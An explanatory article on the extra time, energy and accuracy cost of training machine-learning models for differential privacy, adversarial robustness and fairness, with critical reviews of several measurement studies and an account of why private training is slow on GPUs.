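# The cost of training AI models for privacy, robustness and fairness, and the evidence across hardware

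## What do these training methods guarantee, and what counts as their cost?

Developers usually train a machine-learning model for accuracy on data that resemble its training data, but some training methods also aim at privacy, robustness or fairness. Differentially private training limits how much the finished model can reveal about any one person in the training data. Adversarial training makes the model harder to fool with deliberately altered inputs. Fairness constraints limit how differently the model treats groups of people. *Trustworthy AI*, a survey by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), lists privacy, robustness and fairness among six dimensions of trustworthy AI, along with environmental well-being, which includes low energy use. Private and adversarial training can conflict with low energy use because both take more computation than ordinary training.

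### One step of ordinary training

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Training changes them in small steps. At each step the software takes a batch of examples, say 256 labeled photographs. In the forward pass it runs the batch through the network's layers and compares the outputs with the correct labels. The result is a loss for each example, a number that is high when the prediction is bad. In the backward pass the software works back through the layers to find the gradient: one value per parameter, giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew. It then moves the parameters a little way against the average gradient of the batch:

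θ ← θ − η · (1/B) Σ ∇L(θ, xᵢ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, B for the number of examples in the batch, L for the loss and η for the step size, or learning rate. The procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and one pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Ordinary software computes only the total gradient of the batch, not the 256 gradients for individual examples.

### Differential privacy

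Differential privacy (DP) compares two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains one extra record. A randomized procedure M, which here means the whole of training, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if for every such pair and every set S of possible results

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget, and smaller values are stricter. δ allows for cases where the e^ε limit fails. In *How to DP-fy ML*, Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) recommend keeping δ well below one divided by the number of records, because in the worst case each record has probability δ of being exposed. They also warn that the guarantee depends on what counts as a record. If one person may contribute 20 training examples, a guarantee of ε = 2 per example weakens to ε = 40 for that person.

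Ignoring δ, one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 2.7 at ε = 1 and almost 3,000 at ε = 8. This also limits how sure an attacker can be that a certain person's record was in the training data. Under a bound in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025), an attacker who starts with even odds can be at most 73% sure at ε = 1 and 99.97% sure at ε = 8, even after a perfect analysis of the model.

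This reading is too pessimistic for the standard private training algorithm. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) computed the full trade-off between an attacker's false alarms and correct hits from the settings of an image classifier with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. An attack that wrongly flags 10% of the people outside the training data can catch at most 61% of the people in it. The ceiling computed from the (ε, δ) pair alone would be above 99.9%. At ε = 1, their conversion tables give a ceiling of roughly 15%, compared with 10% for blind guessing. They also show that ε values cannot be compared directly when δ differs. For example, a mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

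There is no agreed value for ε. NIST, the US standards institute, published the final version of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) in March 2025. More than a year later, Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, still found no standard approach to choosing ε. They noted that the literature recommends values below 1 while practitioners use larger ones. Ponomareva and colleagues call ε ≤ 1 strong and ε ≤ 10 reasonable, and see little or no formal protection above 10. Part of their case for 10 is that complex models remain usefully accurate there, so the loss of accuracy from private training has already influenced the level of privacy that the field accepts.

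The standard algorithm is DP-SGD. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, gave it the form that most deep-learning libraries use. Each step runs as follows:

1. Draw the batch by Poisson subsampling: include each of the N training examples independently with probability q = B/N. The batch size therefore varies, with B as its average.
2. Compute a separate gradient gᵢ for every example in the batch.
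3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C: ḡᵢ = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C). A gradient longer than C shrinks to length C, and a shorter one stays as it is.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random Gaussian noise and divide: g̃ = (1/B) · (Σ ḡᵢ + N(0, σ²C²I)).
5. Update the parameters: θ ← θ − η · g̃.

Clipping caps the influence of any single example at C, and noise with a scale of σ times C masks a contribution of that size. The per-example work in steps 2 and 3 is slow because the surrounding software is designed to compute totals. A separate calculation, called privacy accounting, adds up the privacy loss over all training steps.

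The reported ε depends heavily on the accounting method. For a run of 10,000 steps with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best general theorem available in 2016 gave ε ≈ 9.34. The tighter method of Abadi and colleagues gave ε ≈ 1.26 for the same run, with the same noise and accuracy. But the computed ε holds only if the training matches the method's assumptions. Abadi and colleagues shuffled their data and cut it into fixed-size batches for efficiency, then computed ε as if they had used Poisson subsampling. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, many later papers did the same, although the best proven guarantees for shuffling are weaker. A training speed measured with shuffled batches may therefore come with a weaker guarantee than the one reported.

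### Adversarial training

Small changes to an image, too small for a person to notice, can make an ordinary classifier give the wrong answer. Adversarial training shows the model such altered images while it trains. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the task as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over r in S of L(θ, x + r, y) ]

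The inner part finds the change r to the input x that raises the loss the most, given the correct label y. The outer part finds parameters that keep the loss low despite that change. The set S is the threat model, which specifies the changes an attacker may make. A common choice for images allows each color value to change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, usually written 8/255. A sticker on a road sign falls outside that set, so robustness within the set does not guarantee robustness to stickers.

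Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to search for the worst r. It starts from a random point inside the allowed set and repeats

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)) )

The gradient here is taken with respect to the pixels instead of the parameters. Each step changes every color value by α in the direction that raises the loss, and Π moves any value that exceeds the limit back to it. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a limit of 8. Each step needs its own forward and backward pass.

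Their model's clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it classified correctly, was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same kind of network with ordinary training. Its robust accuracy, the share of attacked images it classified correctly, was 50.0% against a seven-step attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step one.

The drop from 50.0% to 45.8% suggests that "guarantee" is too strong a word for adversarial training. If the inner maximum were exact, a low loss would rule out every allowed attack. PGD only searches for that maximum, so robust accuracy measured with PGD is an upper limit that a better attack may lower. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points for each of several images and kept reaching similar losses. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. This is decent evidence, but a DP guarantee is proved, so it also covers attacks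 that nobody has thought of yet.

### Fairness criteria

According to *The Fairness Field Guide*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan sorted most published fairness criteria into three families.

- Demographic parity requires the same rate of favorable decisions in every group, so that, in an example from a University of Toronto course, 70% of applicants get a mortgage regardless of gender or race.
- Equal error rates require that the model wrongly reject, and wrongly accept, equal shares of the people in each group who deserved the opposite decision.
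- Calibration requires that a score mean the same thing in every group: of the people with a predicted risk of 30%, about 30% should turn out to be cases, whichever group they belong to.

A developer can enforce a fairness criterion by adding a constraint or a penalty to the loss, or by adjusting the decision thresholds after training. Many of these criteria are incompatible with each other, and a model may satisfy a criterion on one population but fail it on another. Researchers who report a cost of fairness therefore need to state the criterion and the data they used.

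### Kinds of cost

Researchers most often report cost as training time. Training time depends on throughput (the number of examples processed per second) and on how many examples the method needs. A method with normal throughput still takes three times as long if it needs three times as many epochs.

Memory matters mainly when a run does not fit, because the developer must then split the batches, add chips or shrink the model. A model with 100 million parameters at four bytes each has a gradient of 400 megabytes, so a simple DP-SGD program that holds 64 separate gradients at once needs about 26 gigabytes for them alone. Energy is average power multiplied by time. Chips draw less power when their arithmetic units are idle, so a run that takes four times as long may use less than four times the electricity.

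Figures for a single training run leave out the runs needed for tuning. DP-SGD adds a clipping length and a noise level to the usual settings. Ponomareva and colleagues advise tuning the clipping length jointly with the learning rate, which multiplies the number of trial runs. Trial runs on private data also leak information, so a rigorous ε has to account for them.

Lost clean accuracy and additional training data also count as costs. At a fixed ε, developers can recover accuracy by using larger batches and more steps, or by adding training examples. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore think the useful question is how much computation and data a developer needs for reasonable privacy and accuracy. A figure for any one of these costs means little unless the others stay fixed.

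All of these costs arise during training, but the operator also pays for every query. A DP-SGD model costs the same per query as an ordinary model of equal size. Training for robustness can raise the cost per query because it can require a larger network. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some gave the same answer to every input, and good results took much larger networks.

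### Chips and memory

Most training is done on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of simple arithmetic units that apply the same instruction to many numbers at once. Nvidia's recent GPUs also contain tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of a matrix in one operation, usually at reduced numerical precision. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is built around a large fixed grid of multipliers. The intelligence processing unit (IPU) from the British company Graphcore spreads its memory across the chip, close to its many cores.

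Fast arithmetic helps only if a chip can also fetch data quickly enough. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its arithmetic units. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations and fetches 1.5 trillion bytes per second must perform 200 operations on each byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. Multiplying large matrices reaches this ratio because each number is used in many multiplications. Adding noise to a gradient falls far short, with about one addition per number. Such work is memory-bound, which means that memory bandwidth limits its speed and faster arithmetic doesn't improve it.

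### The choice of baseline

An overhead factor is the cost of a method divided by the cost of ordinary training on the same machine, but "ordinary training" can mean several things. In an invented example, a private training run takes 60 minutes and ends at 80% accuracy.

| Ordinary run used for comparison | Time | Overhead factor |
|---|---|---|
| The same program without clipping and noise, same number of epochs | 40 min | 1.5 |
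| The fastest ordinary program, same number of epochs | 20 min | 3 |
| The fastest ordinary program, until accuracy stops improving | 10 min | 6 |
| The fastest ordinary program, until it reaches 80% | 4 min | 15 |

Every factor in the table is correct. The factor of 1.5 measures only the work added by clipping and noise, and excludes how slow the rest of the program is. The factor of 6 would matter to a developer deciding whether to train privately at all. The factor of 15 compares training at equal accuracy, so it counts lost accuracy as extra time.

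### Inherent cost and implementation cost

An inherent cost is one that no algorithm, software or chip can avoid if the guarantee is to hold. Measurements can't show that a cost is inherent, because someone may later find a better method. That requires a lower-bound proof, which shows that every method with the guarantee has at least a certain cost. Such a proof exists for private training with convex losses, which have a single valley, as in logistic regression. Ponomareva and colleagues report that variants of DP-SGD end within about √p/(εn) of the lowest possible training loss, where p is the number of parameters, n is the number of examples and ε is the privacy parameter. Apart from logarithmic factors, this is optimal for convex losses in general. Training without privacy can reach the lowest loss, so the gap is due to the privacy guarantee itself. The gap halves when the dataset doubles.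 Neural networks do not have convex losses, and the corresponding limit for them is unknown.

An implementation cost comes from present software or hardware, and a developer can reveal it by building a faster version with the same guarantee. The survey reports, for example, that DP-SGD ran orders of magnitude slower than ordinary training in the TensorFlow library, but about 1.5 times slower in JAX, a newer library. Most of the TensorFlow slowdown was therefore avoidable. The remaining factor of 1.5 is harder to classify, because Ponomareva and colleagues know of no way to compute per-example gradients as fast as a batch total, but this doesn't prove that none exists.

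Some costs fit neither description. Better accounting cut ε from 9.34 to 1.26 without any change to the program or chip. The earlier figure was too high because it came from a loose proof, so anyone aiming for a fixed ε could now add less noise.

A speedup also doesn't count as a saving if it makes something else worse. Some libraries clip the average gradient of a small group of examples instead of each example's gradient. This is faster and uses less memory, but it needs more noise for the same privacy guarantee, which lowers accuracy.

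## What have studies that measured the cost directly found?

Few researchers have trained the same model with and without one of these guarantees on the same machine and recorded the cost of both runs. Kandakatla did so for images, text and tabular data in *The Trust Tax of Privacy and Robustness*, a paper for the 2026 ICAIIC conference. Kandakatla uses "trust tax" to mean the extra time, energy and money that private and adversarial training take.

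### The trust tax

All the runs used one Nvidia V100, a data-center GPU from 2017. The image model, ResNet-18, has 11.2 million parameters and classified images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The text model, DistilBERT, has 66.4 million parameters and classified film reviews from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. A tiny network with 2,400 parameters predicted sales at the drugstore chain Rossmann from tabular data.

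Adversarial training used PGD with ten steps and a limit of 8/255. For private training, Kandakatla used Opacus, a DP library for PyTorch, with its default clipping method, Poisson subsampling and δ = 10⁻⁵. The image and tabular models trained for 120 epochs and the text model for 18. Each result is an average over three random seeds.

| Model | Method | Overhead factor | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
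| ResNet-18, images | PGD | 4.07 | 60.2% robust accuracy |
| ResNet-18, images | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | 3.55 | Clean accuracy falls from 86.7% to 56.4% |
| ResNet-18, images | DP-SGD, ε = 4 | 3.55 | Clean accuracy falls to 53.3% |
| ResNet-18, images | DP-SGD, ε = 2 | 3.54 | Clean accuracy falls to 45.9% |
| Small network, tabular | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | 2.96 | Prediction error rises by 31.2% |
| DistilBERT, text | PGD | about 1.0 | No loss reported |

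Kandakatla reports no private training for the text model and did not test any fairness method.

The time overhead of private training was the same at every ε, because a stricter privacy budget (a smaller ε) means a larger noise scale σ, and multiplying random numbers by a larger σ takes no longer. With a fixed number of epochs, a smaller ε therefore lowers accuracy but does not lengthen training.

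The extra energy that privacy requires depends on whether training stops after a fixed number of epochs or at a target accuracy. Naidu, Diddee and colleagues (2021) tested both in *Towards Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, fine-tuning the language model BERT to sort news articles by topic. Ten epochs took 49.9 watt-hours at ε = 0.5, 1.06 times the 47.1 watt-hours used without privacy. Training to 52% accuracy took 287.3 watt-hours at ε = 0.5, 18 times the 16 watt-hours used without privacy.

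The factor of 18 is probably too high. The private model needed 19 epochs and the ordinary one 6, which explains only a factor of 3.2. The rest comes from the energy per epoch, which was about 15 watt-hours for the private model and 2.7 for the ordinary one. Both had used about 5 watt-hours per epoch in the ten-epoch comparison, so some setting other than the noise must have changed between the two experiments. At the energy per epoch measured in the ten-epoch comparison, the factor would be about 3.4.

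Sometimes the extra energy used by private training can't be expressed as a multiple, because the private model doesn't reach the accuracy being compared. Naidu and colleagues also trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The ordinary version reached 70% accuracy with 0.38 watt-hours, but the private version, at ε = 2, had not reached 70% after 200 epochs.

### Problems with the trust tax figures

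The factor of 3.55 applies to default software. Kandakatla lists several faster methods that the study left out, including ghost clipping and FlashDP for private training and "Free" and YOPO for adversarial training. The faster DP-SGD programs remove much of the overhead without weakening the privacy guarantee. Kandakatla says the aim was to measure standard tools, not to find the lowest possible overhead. In Entrepreneur's *This Is the Hidden 'AI Tax' That Founders Need to Budget For*, Kandakatla omits that caveat and warns start-ups that privacy or robustness could multiply a $10,000 training bill by three or four.

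The accuracy figures are also weak evidence. Ordinary training reached only 86.7% on CIFAR-10, where Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% with this kind of network. Private training reached only 56.4%, and better-tuned private training does much better at the same ε. The 30-point loss is therefore a difference between two poorly tuned runs. For the tabular model, Kandakatla excluded two ordinary runs because of data-loading errors, so the ordinary-training figure used to calculate the factor of 2.96 may come from a single run.

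The reported 4.07-fold increase in training time from adversarial training looks too low. Ten attack steps and one update need up to eleven forward and backward passes, where ordinary training needs one. Either more than half of the ordinary run went to work that the attack did not repeat, such as loading images, or the attack did less than the paper describes. The robust accuracy of 60.2% somewhat supports the second explanation, because Mądry and colleagues got only 45.8% to 50.0% with a wider network. Kandakatla tested the model only with the attack used in training and acknowledges that a stronger one would probably lower the score.

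The factor of 1.0 for text is harder to believe. Kandakatla suggests that data loading and other fixed work hid the time added by the attack because the model is small. But DistilBERT has six times as many parameters as ResNet-18, for which the same attack quadrupled the time. A limit of 8/255 also makes sense for pixels but not for words, and the paper does not explain how the attack altered a sentence or report robust accuracy for text. This result is not good evidence that training language models for robustness takes no extra time.

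Kandakatla attributes most of the overhead to per-example clipping, which breaks large matrix multiplications into memory-bound pieces and leaves the chip's tensor cores idle. The paper contains no utilization figures to support this. It cites a preprint called "The Hidden Cost of Privacy" for low tensor-core use, but the preprint number in the reference belongs to *TPU v4* by Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023), which describes a Google supercomputer, not private training.

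The explanation may still be right. *FlashDP* (2025) gives a similar one, that separate gradients prevent the GPU from combining operations efficiently. Kandakatla's energy figures fit the explanation less well, at least for adversarial training, where time and energy both rose by a factor of 4.07. The chip therefore drew the same average power in both runs, whereas idle tensor cores should have lowered it. The increase in dollar cost adds no information, because Kandakatla calculated it by multiplying the time by $2.48 per hour.

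With default Opacus on a V100 and a fixed number of epochs, private training of small models plausibly takes about three to three and a half times as long as ordinary training. This is the only case for which the evidence supports an estimate.

### Differential privacy in federated learning

*PrivacyBench* (Obiefuna, Oyeneye and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger figure for DP combined with federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data. For example, each hospital trains on its own patients' data and sends only its parameter changes to a server, which averages them. Secure aggregation adds cryptography so that the server sees only the combined changes.

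Obiefuna and colleagues simulated three such parties on two Nvidia T4 GPUs. They trained ResNet-18 and a larger transformer on brain scans showing four stages of dementia and on photographs of eight kinds of skin lesion. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on the brain scans, with factors calculated from the times and energies they reported.

| Training | Accuracy | Time (s) | Time factor | Energy (kWh) | Energy factor |
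|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 585 | 1.0 | 0.026 | 1.0 |
| DP alone | 57% | 506 | 0.9 | 0.017 | 0.7 |
| Federated | 98% | 684 | 1.2 | 0.036 | 1.4 |
| Federated, secure aggregation | 98% | 1,048 | 1.8 | 0.041 | 1.6 |
| Federated + DP, fixed clipping by server | 13% | 14,137 | 24.2 | 0.734 | 28.2 |
| Federated + DP, adaptive clipping by server | 13% | 8,917 | 15.2 | 0.265 | 10.2 |
| Federated + DP, noise added by each party | 13% | 211 | 0.4 | 0.021 | 0.8 |

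The drawbacks of federated learning were small, with or without secure aggregation. On the skin photographs, both versions took about as long as ordinary training and were two percentage points less accurate. Adding differential privacy to federated learning cut accuracy from 98% to 13% on the brain scans and from 81% to 18% on the skin photographs.

The paper's figures for the overhead are inconsistent. The introduction gives 16 times the training time and 20 times the energy, the same figures as in an earlier conference abstract, *Privacy Isn't Free*. The results table gives an "overhead factor" of 24, which is a ratio of times, but the factors in the same column for federated learning (1.4) and secure aggregation (1.6) are ratios of energy. The energy figure for the slowest run is also doubtful. At the ordinary run's rate of emissions per kWh, the slowest run's reported 0.069 kg of CO₂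 would correspond to about 0.16 kWh, not the reported 0.734 kWh. That would make the energy factor about 6 instead of 28.

Obiefuna and colleagues tried four ways of adding the noise for differential privacy in federated learning, and none produced a useful model. This gives some support to their conclusion that the two techniques are fundamentally incompatible and that bad settings were not to blame, but the details point to a failed configuration.

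An accuracy of 13% is below the 25% that random guessing would give with four classes. The model probably gave every scan the same label, which was correct for 13% of them. This fits its Matthews correlation of 0, the score for predictions unrelated to the correct answers. The time overhead of such a run measures only how long the software ran before it stopped. That explains why three runs with the same useless accuracy took from 211 to 14,137 seconds.

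The settings made success unlikely, with a strict privacy budget (ε of 0.5 or 1), only three parties and only five rounds of averaging. A server that clips can clip only each party's whole update, so the noise has to hide a whole hospital's data rather than one patient's. With the listed clipping length of 1 and noise multiplier of 1, the average of the three updates has a length of at most 1, while the noise, spread over 11.7 million parameters, has a length of about 1,100. Private training can work at a ratio like this over thousands of steps, because the noise partly cancels out while the signal adds up, but five rounds are far too few. More parties would also help, because the noise has to hide only one party's update, however many take part.

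It is also unclear what privacy guarantee these runs had. In DP-SGD, ε depends on the noise multiplier, the sampling rate and the number of steps. Obiefuna and colleagues instead treat a multiplier of 1 as standard for ε = 1, and their noise formula then divides by ε again. They did not test more parties, a looser privacy budget or training without noise, and they note that production systems already combine the two techniques. The results show that a careless combination can fail completely, but they do not establish how much privacy reduces performance in federated learning.

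### Energy and carbon emissions

For adversarial training, the study that looked most directly at carbon emissions is a 2024 magazine article by Hasan, Shahid and Imteaj, *Evaluating Sustainability and Social Costs of Adversarial Training in Machine Learning*. They trained a network on MNIST using two ordinary processors and no GPU. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes the image in a single step, instead of PGD. Ordinary training used 0.0055 kWh. Adversarial training used between 0.0177 and 0.0182 kWh, or 3.2 to 3.3 times as much.

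Training used nearly the same energy at all ten limits that Hasan and colleagues set on changes to the images, from 0.01 to 0.9, although they had expected larger changes to need more. A larger change takes no more arithmetic than a small one. The gain in robust accuracy, however, varied widely, from 3 to 62 points. Against an FGSM attack with a limit of 0.49, the ordinary model had 27.9% accuracy, the model trained with a limit of 0.01 had 31.3%, and the one trained with a limit of 0.5 had 90.3%. A stronger attack than FGSM might reduce those gains.

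The article reports about 0.005 grams of CO₂ per adversarial run, but the unit must be mislabeled and should be kilograms. Each run used 0.018 kWh, so 0.005 grams would mean less than a third of a gram per kilowatt-hour, while a typical grid emits hundreds of grams. Hasan and colleagues also propose an index that divides the additional emissions by the change in accuracy and multiplies the result by the social cost of carbon. For the training phase, they used accuracy on unaltered images, which hardly changed. Dividing by differences as small as 0.0002 made the index switch between positive and negative, so this version contains no information about robustness.

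More recently, in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, Catal, Rani and Gall (2025) fine-tuned six code-writing models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on an Nvidia H100, a much newer chip than the V100, and compared ordinary training with DP-SGD at ε = 10, 1 and 0.1. Energy and time both rose with DP-SGD, but not by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.30 for energy), and they concluded that DP causes no meaningful overhead.

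That conclusion is too strong. With one run per setting and only six models of very different sizes, the test could easily miss a substantial increase. The factor of increase for each model would have been more informative than the p-value. A low overhead is plausible here, though, because Catal and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices. The per-example gradients then cover only those matrices, so storing and clipping them takes far less memory and computation. The result can't be extended to training all of a model's parameters.

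Direct figures for fairness are even rarer. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) gives run times for fine-tuning CLIP, a model that links images and text, on medical data with an Nvidia A100. Ordinary fine-tuning took 0.08 hours. With FairCLIP, a method that aims to reduce differences between groups, it took 0.22 hours, about 2.8 times as long. For a larger version of the model, the times were 0.23 and 0.45 hours, a factor of about 2.0. These ratios would include any difference in the number of epochs.

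Naidu, Obiefuna, Hasan, Catal and their colleagues all estimated energy with CodeCarbon, a program that tracks the power use of a computer's processors. Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, compared its estimates with readings from an electricity meter at the wall socket while 50 models answered queries on a workstation. CodeCarbon's estimates were always too low, with errors of up to 40%, partly because software cannot measure the power used by the power supply or the cooling. Fischer did not test training, but the same limitation applies there. Some of the error cancels out when the two runs being compared use the same machine. Measurement error could easily account for an overhead factor of 1.06, but not for a factor of 3.

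### Requirements for a sound measurement

None of these studies compared well-tuned runs using the fastest available code on several chips. A sound study would tune the ordinary and protected runs separately and count the compute used for tuning. It would also report the time per step and the number of steps separately, so that readers could work out the extra training time both for equal epochs and for equal accuracy.

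Running the private training program with the noise switched off is an easy and useful control, because it separates the effect of the noise from the effects of the program's other changes. In *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (2026), neural networks trained this way (ε = ∞) still lost accuracy. The paper attributes this loss to other differences in the program, such as clipping and fewer epochs.

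The guarantees must also match. Private training runs must use the same ε, δ and definition of a record, and draw batches in the way the privacy calculation assumes. Adversarial training runs must use the same limit on changes to the input and be tested against a strong attack that was not used in training. Both the ordinary and the protected run need the best available code.

A difference in training time between chips does not reliably predict the difference in energy use. In *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (2025), the same weather-model training job took 140 hours on four A100 GPUs and 105 hours on four H100s, but used almost the same energy (120.7 and 115.6 kWh). Researchers therefore need to measure both time and energy on every chip they compare.

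Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested more than 70 Nvidia GPUs in *Part-time Power Measurements* and found that the built-in power sensor covers only half of the running time on a V100 and a quarter on an A100 or H100. Over a long run, the resulting errors mostly average out, unless the readings keep falling at the same point in a repeating cycle. This could have happened to Kandakatla, who read the power once per training step. On an A100 with a repeating load, Yang and colleagues cut the spread of the errors from as much as 30% to under 5% by inserting short delays that shifted the load relative to the sensor.

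Even then, the readings were off by about 5% in either direction, by a different amount on each card. This error largely cancels out when both runs use the same card, but not when comparing chips. An external meter avoids this error, but one that measures the whole machine also counts the power drawn by parts other than the GPU. According to *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025), subtracting the power of an idle machine is only a naive correction. An unbiased figure for the GPU requires an estimate of the power that the software sensors miss while the machine is busy.

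## Why is private training slow, and how much of the slowdown does better software remove?

Kandakatla's image model took about 3.5 times as long to train with DP-SGD, although clipping gradients and adding noise take little arithmetic. Most of the extra time goes into computing a separate gradient for every example, which GPUs and their software do inefficiently.

### Separate gradients on a GPU

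Most of a network's parameters are in layers that multiply their input by a matrix of weights. A layer with d inputs and p outputs has d × p weights. For each training example, the forward pass produces the layer's input, a list a of d numbers. The backward pass produces a list e of p numbers, which measure how fast the loss would rise as each of the layer's outputs increased. The gradient for the weight that connects input j to output k is aⱼ · eₖ.

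In ordinary training, the software stacks the a's of all B examples into one matrix and the e's into another, then multiplies the two, which sums the gradients across examples. The GPU performs about 2B operations for each number it writes to memory, and it never stores the individual gradients. To get separate gradients, the GPU must write B tables of d × p numbers. According to *FlashDP*, the default Opacus method then reads these tables back once to compute their lengths, again to clip them and again to add them up. Each of these steps does only one or two operations per number, so they are memory-bound.

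The alternative is to process one example at a time. This saves memory, but the GPU can no longer work on many examples at once. *Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping* (Lee and Kifer, 2020) reports that this made training up to two orders of magnitude slower. Developers had little choice at the time, because the main libraries gave them only the total gradient for each batch. *Enabling Fast Differentially Private SGD via Just-in-Time Compilation and Vectorization* (Subramani, Vadivelu and Kamath, 2021) says that in 2018 one of PyTorch's creators called separate gradients impossible with the techniques PyTorch then used, and another estimated that supporting them would mean changing more than 5,000 lines of code.

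### Memory and time in one training step

A benchmark of private training software on Nvidia's V100 and A100 GPUs included ViT-Base, an image model with 86.6 million parameters. At four bytes per parameter, one example's gradient takes up 346 megabytes. Without privacy, a V100 with 32 gigabytes of memory could process 216 images at a time, but storing a separate gradient for each would take about 75 gigabytes. With Opacus, a private training library that stores these separate gradients, the limit fell to 28 images, whose gradients take up 9.7 gigabytes. The parameters, the layer outputs needed for the backward pass and temporary copies share the remaining memory.

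A lower limit doesn't change the trained model, because the software can split a batch of 1,000 images into 36 groups of up to 28, instead of 5 groups of up to 216, and update the parameters only after the last group. But smaller groups use the GPU less efficiently, and some models don't fit at all. Bu, Wang and colleagues (2022) reported in *Differentially Private Optimization on Large Model at Small Cost* that Opacus could not fit even one example into 24 gigabytes for GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters.

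The same benchmark includes a breakdown of the training time on an A100:

| Part of the training step | Ordinary (ms) | Opacus (ms) | Added (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 81 | 102 | 21 |
| Backward pass | 164 | 681 | 517 |
| Clipping | 0 | 27 | 27 |
| Optimizer step | 38 | 100 | 62 |
| Total | 283 | 910 | 627 |

The backward pass, where Opacus computes the separate gradients, accounts for 82% of the added time. Clipping them takes only 27 milliseconds, so faster clipping would save very little. The optimizer step probably takes longer because Opacus also draws the noise there.

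### Ghost clipping

To clip a gradient, the software needs to know only its length. For a layer that handles one list of inputs per example, the squared length is

Σⱼ Σₖ (aⱼ eₖ)² = (Σⱼ aⱼ²) · (Σₖ eₖ²) = ‖a‖² · ‖e‖²

If a = (1, 2) and e = (3, 1), the gradient's four entries are 3, 1, 6 and 2, and their squares add up to 50. The shortcut adds up the squares in a and in e separately, then multiplies the two sums, which gives 5 × 10 = 50 without computing any of the four entries. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the software squares the 2,000 numbers in a and e, which ordinary training already computes, instead of computing a million gradient entries.

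Ian Goodfellow published this shortcut in 2015. The method built on it, ghost clipping, works as follows:

1. Run a forward and a backward pass, and compute each example's squared gradient length in every layer.
2. Add up the squared lengths over all layers and take the square root, which gives ‖gᵢ‖, the length of the example's whole gradient.
3. Compute the clipping factor cᵢ = min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖).
4. Multiply each example's loss by its cᵢ and run a second backward pass on the total. Because the software treats cᵢ as a constant, the result is Σ cᵢgᵢ, the sum of the clipped gradients.
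5. Add the noise and update the parameters as usual.

DP-SGD doesn't need separate gradients. The result without them is the same apart from rounding, so the privacy guarantee and the accuracy don't change.

Goodfellow's formula covers only layers that connect every input to every output. Lee and Kifer worked out how to compute each example's gradient length for several other kinds of layer, including those in image and language models, and combined this with the second backward pass. With batches of 128, their programs ran 54 to 94 times faster than a simple loop over the examples.

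### Avoiding the second backward pass

A backward pass has two parts that take about the same amount of compute. One computes e for every layer, and the other combines a and e into the gradient for the weights. The forward pass takes about as much compute as either part. Ordinary training therefore does three units of work, while ghost clipping does five because it runs the whole backward pass twice.

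Bu and colleagues remove the two extra units with a method they call book-keeping. Their program keeps the e's from the first backward pass. After computing the clipping factors, it multiplies each example's e by cᵢ and combines the results with the a's in one large matrix multiplication, as in ordinary training. It also skips computing the unclipped gradient in the first pass, because DP-SGD never uses it.

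| Method | Backward passes | Arithmetic compared with ordinary training | Main extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1.0 | None |
| Opacus, default | 1 | 1.3 | One gradient per example |
| Ghost clipping | 2 | 1.7, plus computing lengths | Tables for computing lengths |
| Book-keeping | 1 | 1.0, plus computing lengths | Tables for computing lengths |

Opacus does a third more arithmetic than ordinary training, but it took 3.2 times as long in the A100 breakdown. Most of the extra time must therefore come from moving data and using the chip inefficiently, both of which result from the implementation.

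On GPT-2, book-keeping needs 3% more arithmetic than ordinary training and less than 1% more memory, but it ran at 0.83 times the ordinary speed, so training took about 20% longer. Bu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the way PyTorch runs added code during the backward pass, and they expect custom GPU code to close it.

### Long texts and large images

The simple formula fails when a layer handles many positions per example, such as the words of a text. The example's gradient is then a sum over all T positions, and its squared length is

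Σₜ Σᵤ (aₜ · aᵤ)(eₜ · eᵤ)

where t and u each run over all positions. The software has to compare every position with every other, which takes two tables of T × T numbers. These tables are smaller than the gradient itself only if 2T² is less than the number of weights, d × p. For short restaurant reviews with about 100 words or word fragments, 2T² is 20,000, and a layer of GPT-2 has two to four million weights. At 4,096 positions, 2T² is about 34 million, and the shortcut can take more memory than the gradient it is meant to avoid.

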